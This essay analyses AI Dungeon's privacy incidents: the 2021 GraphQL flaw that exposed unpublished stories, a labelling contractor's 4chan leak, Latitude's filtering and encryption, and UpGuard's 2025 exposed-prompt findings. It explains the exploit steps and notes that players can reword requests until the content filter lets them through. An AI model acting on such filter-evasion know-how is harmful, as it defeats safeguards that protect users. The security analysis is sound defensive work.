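AI Dungeon stories were never as private as a diary, since each turn sent text through Latitude's and OpenAI's computers. But most people would mind an employee reading their sexual fantasies far more than a program processing them. In *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible*, AetherDevSecOps, the engineer who found the security flaw, pointed out another problem. Players now had to stop and consider whether each input was appropriate. That affected everyone who knew about the policy, including people whose stories the filter never flagged.

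### How outsiders could read unpublished stories

The security flaw had nothing to do with the filter. It was in the part of AI Dungeon's API that handled votes, and it worked like this:

1. When a player voted on a story, the player's app sent the story's number to Latitude's server. The server replied with a record of the story, which was supposed to contain only a few details, such as the number of votes.
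2. The API used GraphQL, a query language in which the program making a request lists the details it wants back. An outsider could add the story's full text and the player's username to the list, and the server would supply them.
3. The server did this for unpublished stories too, without checking that the person asking was entitled to see them.
4. Latitude numbered stories in sequence. An outsider could start at 1 and count upwards, with no need to know that a particular story existed.

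Nothing slowed AetherDevSecOps's requests. They ran at about 1,000 a minute and totalled 424,000, which would take roughly seven hours. At that rate, one person could have gone through every story number, up to about 72.5 million, in about 50 days. The oldest stories at risk dated from 16 December 2019.

Latitude had no hourly limit on votes and no automatic alert for unusual traffic. AetherDevSecOps suggested a limit of 500 votes an hour, which would have stretched the seven hours to about five weeks. An attacker could get around such a limit by renting hundreds of computers, so the engineer also recommended automatically alerting a developer whenever traffic jumped far above normal.

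AetherDevSecOps had found the same flaw once before. Latitude fixed it after the first report, but it came back. The engineer concluded that reporting it quietly had been a mistake and published the second report as "leverage", so that players would know about the problem and press Latitude to take security seriously.

Several other functions, such as saving stories and posting comments, had the same weakness. Latitude disabled about half a dozen of them, including the one that delivered players' typed feedback. The site did not tell players that their feedback was no longer being delivered. Some players may have tried to use it to complain about the filter in the week the filter went live.

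### What the engineer's figures show

AetherDevSecOps downloaded the 343,000 adventures that players created from Thursday 15 to Sunday 18 April 2021. To get a fairer picture of what players typed, the engineer removed multiplayer games, copied adventures, opening scenarios and everything the AI wrote, and kept no more than five adventures per player. This left 188,000 adventures with 3.9 million player inputs.

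A program then searched the inputs for two sets of words. Adventures containing a word used only in sexual contexts counted as explicit. Those containing a word that was unsuitable for work but not necessarily sexual counted as NSFW, as did all explicit adventures.

| | Adventures | Share of the 188,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| NSFW, including explicit | 87,300 | 46.3% |
| Explicit | 59,100 | 31.4% |

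Vice reported that roughly half of the game's content was porn. That overstates the result, because about a third of the NSFW adventures contained only the ambiguous words. The figures also count whole adventures, which averaged about 21 player inputs each. One word in one input was enough to classify an adventure as NSFW, so a long quest with a single crude joke could count the same as a story that was sexual throughout.

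AetherDevSecOps made a similar slip by writing that almost half of the "userbase" was involved with NSFW stories. The analysis counted adventures, not players, so someone who wrote five adventures, one of them sexual, would add one to the NSFW total and four to the rest.

The engineer called the percentages lower bounds because the word lists were incomplete. This is reasonable for the explicit figure, since a longer list would match more stories. It is less convincing for the NSFW figure, because the ambiguous words could also match stories with nothing sexual in them.

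The search could not identify minors. It also left out the AI's replies, so it can't show how often the model introduced prohibited content. It shows that four ordinary days of play produced tens of thousands of stories that their writers would probably not want a stranger to read. AetherDevSecOps compared stealing the data to hacking an adult website, with the same potential for blackmail.

A filter for sexual content involving minors would probably flag sexual stories more often than others. Employees checking false flags would therefore often have read strangers' legal erotica.

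### Latitude's account of the flaw

Latitude did not tell its players about the breach until nearly six months later, according to Gizmodo Australia (2021). The company said it had spent the time reviewing the data with outside specialists to work out whose it was. It said the data the engineer obtained included unpublished stories, the usernames attached to them and invitation codes for multiplayer games, but no passwords or email addresses. The usernames made the breach more serious because many people use the same username on several sites.

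In a later help page, *2021 API Vulnerability*, Latitude admits that it took too long to disclose the breach and says that the engineer went public as a result. AetherDevSecOps instead cited the return of a flaw that Latitude had already fixed once, and published only nine days after telling Latitude about it.

Latitude says the engineer had access from 15 to 19 April, while AetherDevSecOps describes a few hours on the night of 18 April. AetherDevSecOps's account is more plausible, since seven hours was enough time for all the requests. Latitude may have confused the dates when players created the stories with the dates when the engineer copied them.

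Latitude believes that nobody else used the flaw. It may have good grounds, because server records can show unusual traffic after the fact, but it has not explained how it ruled out earlier access. It had no alerts in place at the time, and neither side has said how long the flaw could be exploited. AetherDevSecOps promised that they had deleted the stories, but Latitude can't confirm that either.

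### The contractor who posted stories on 4chan

The second leak came about a month later and had a different cause, though Latitude says people often treat the two as one. Latitude traced the 100 or so excerpts on 4chan to Taskup, a company it had never hired. According to the AI Dungeon help page about the incident, OpenAI then investigated and found that the firm it paid to label data was using Taskup. A single Taskup contractor had posted the excerpts.

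The contractor was labelling text to help OpenAI identify prohibited content. Latitude knew that OpenAI's systems received players' text, but says it did not know that OpenAI was sharing some AI Dungeon stories for people to read and label, and had not given permission.

The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify one player. Latitude thinks the player may have typed real names and places into a story. Nobody published the information, but the claim shows how a story can identify someone even without usernames, because people put themselves and their acquaintances into fiction.

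OpenAI does not appear to have published an account of its investigation, so everything known about it comes from Latitude, which had an interest in showing that others were at fault. Latitude accepts blame for the slow disclosure. Its lawyers had advised it to say nothing publicly until it had reported the leak to all the relevant authorities under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Latitude now calls that advice wrong and says it no longer works with those lawyers.

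Better security on Latitude's servers would not have prevented this leak, because the contractor had access to the stories as part of the job. The leak is therefore better evidence about the risks of human review than the API flaw is. Latitude's own reviewers were employees rather than subcontractors, and there are no reports that any of them leaked a story. But the leak was the kind of thing some players had feared when they objected to strangers reading their stories, and it happened at a company most of them had probably never heard of.

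### The Walls Approach

Latitude ended staff review in August 2021 and conceded that players had been right to call it an invasion of privacy. It has not explained why OpenAI stopped requiring it. The likely reason is the deal the two companies made that month on rerouting flagged requests.

Latitude's present policy, which it calls the Walls Approach, restricts what the AI can write without penalizing the player. According to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, the game generates several possible replies to each input and runs them through a filter. If one fails, the game can show the player another. If they all fail, nobody reviews the episode, and the player gets a message that explains the problem and suggests ways to continue.

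Generating several replies per turn makes false flags less disruptive. If the filter wrongly blocked one reply in 20 and the errors were independent, the filter would block all three replies in a set of three only once in 8,000 turns. Real errors would coincide more often, because three replies in a story about a mother are all likely to mention her children.

Latitude's rules in 2026 still follow this approach. According to its *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?*, the team reads unpublished content only if a player gives permission when asking for support or sends in a passage as feedback.

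For published stories, Latitude's current Community Guidelines count high school pupils as minors, even if the author adds a note that all the characters are adults. Latitude can block a story that breaks the rules or stop its author from publishing, and it can ban people from the game for serious or repeated violations.

Unlisted stories don't appear in searches, but anyone with the link can read them. Latitude exempts them from moderation if they are for personal use, though it is unclear how it would know who has received the link without investigating.

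The wording of the limit on private stories also varies from page to page. The current guidelines cover content "suggesting" the sexual exploitation of children as well as content that promotes or glorifies it. If Latitude applied the broader wording strictly, the filter might again block survivors like CabbieCat from writing about their own experiences, although no employee would read the stories and nobody would lose an account.

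### What encryption does not protect

Latitude now encrypts stored stories so that nobody can read them without a digital key. This protects players if a thief copies the database but not the keys. It doesn't protect the text during play, because on every turn Latitude's software has to decrypt part of the story and send it to the language model, which needs readable text to continue it.

Latitude also holds the encryption keys. Its *What’s the difference between Published, Unlisted, and Private Visibility?* says that even the company's staff "cannot see" private stories. That is probably true of most employees in their normal work, but because Latitude can decrypt a story for its owner, it has the technical means to decrypt it for someone else. Players are relying on Latitude's rules and internal controls as well as on encryption.

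Latitude considered keeping each key on the player's own device instead, but decided against it. In *How does AI Dungeon encrypt player data?*, Latitude says that players who forgot their passwords would permanently lose all their stories, and that this would already have happened to thousands of people. It also considers the extra security minimal, since the text has to be readable when it reaches the AI anyway.

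The point about lost passwords is good, but the claim about security is weaker, because the model needs only the recent part of the story a player is working on. Storing the keys only on players' devices would keep everything else, including years of finished stories, out of reach of both Latitude and anyone who broke into its servers. It would also have made the 2021 flaw far less harmful. Latitude's current encryption might not have helped much then, because the server decrypts a story for any request that appears legitimate, and the flaw let improper requests pass that check.

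In August 2022, intruders who had changed the pictures on AI Dungeon's home page also found a backup file of old requests to the AI, with players' inputs and the model's replies in readable form. According to Latitude's *Unauthorized Access of S3 Buckets on August 15, 2022*, the intruders obtained 54 minutes' worth of requests from December 2021. The file contained anonymous user numbers instead of names. Players mainly wanted to know why Latitude had kept the requests.

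Latitude told players about this breach the same night, deleted the backup logs and stopped storing requests unless a player opted in. In *What is “Improve the AI”?*, Latitude discloses that it may publish text from players who opt in, without their names, as part of a dataset.

Other companies may also handle readable text. Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* says that a firm called Hive gives each of the AI's replies a safety score. According to Latitude, Hive deletes the replies immediately, nobody there looks at them, and Hive does not train its models on them. The companies that run the language models also receive the text that players write. Latitude says that it now demands stricter data protection from its suppliers, which is the right lesson from Taskup, but players have no easy way to check.

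### When nobody reviews

Ending staff review made it harder for Latitude to find out how often its filter is wrong, because no one now reads flagged stories. The company can learn from passages players choose to send in, but few people are likely to volunteer their most private ones, and someone who wanted prohibited content has no reason to report that the filter let it through. Players can also keep rewording a request until it works, with no risk to their accounts. If a player used a story to describe the abuse of a real child, no employee would notice.

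It is hard to say how much staff review achieved on any of these points. Latitude never reported how many violations its employees confirmed, or whether they found evidence of a real crime. The company ran the system for less than four months and used a poor filter to select what the reviewers saw.

Research by the security firm UpGuard gives some idea of what people write when there is no review. In March 2025 UpGuard looked for servers running llama.cpp, free software for operating open language models. A debugging function in the software displays the prompts a model is processing, and its developers warn against turning it on in a live service. UpGuard (2025) found about 400 of these servers on the open internet, and anyone could see the prompts on 117 of them.

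*Security Flaw in AI Chatbots Exposes Explicit User Fantasies* (Kost, 2025), UpGuard's news summary, describes all 117 servers as actively leaking users' prompts. This overstates the leak, since 50 of the servers showed only a standard test question and 44 showed nothing. Three were running long erotic role-plays. UpGuard checked two of those once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios, five of which involved sexual content with fictional children.

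That is just under 5 percent. The figure comes from two servers on one day, and UpGuard could not tell how many people were using them, so it is not a reliable estimate for AI Dungeon or for role-play in general. The study has one advantage over the 2021 analysis, which is that UpGuard's researchers read the material and could identify the characters' ages. AetherDevSecOps only counted words in its sample of 188,000 adventures.

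The exposed prompts, unlike the records available through AI Dungeon's flaw, did not include usernames, but they could still be dangerous if someone connected them to a person. Adam Dodge, who runs an organisation that fights technology-enabled abuse, warned in WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) that such confessions would give a blackmailer considerable leverage.

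Some players left AI Dungeon for services built on open models, partly to escape Latitude's reviewers. The UpGuard case shows that a private model can also expose its users if the person running it makes a mistake. UpGuard could not find out who ran the servers, and its research director, Greg Pollock, thought the operators were probably individuals rather than companies. In 2021, by contrast, AetherDevSecOps could report the flaw to Latitude, and players knew whom to complain to.
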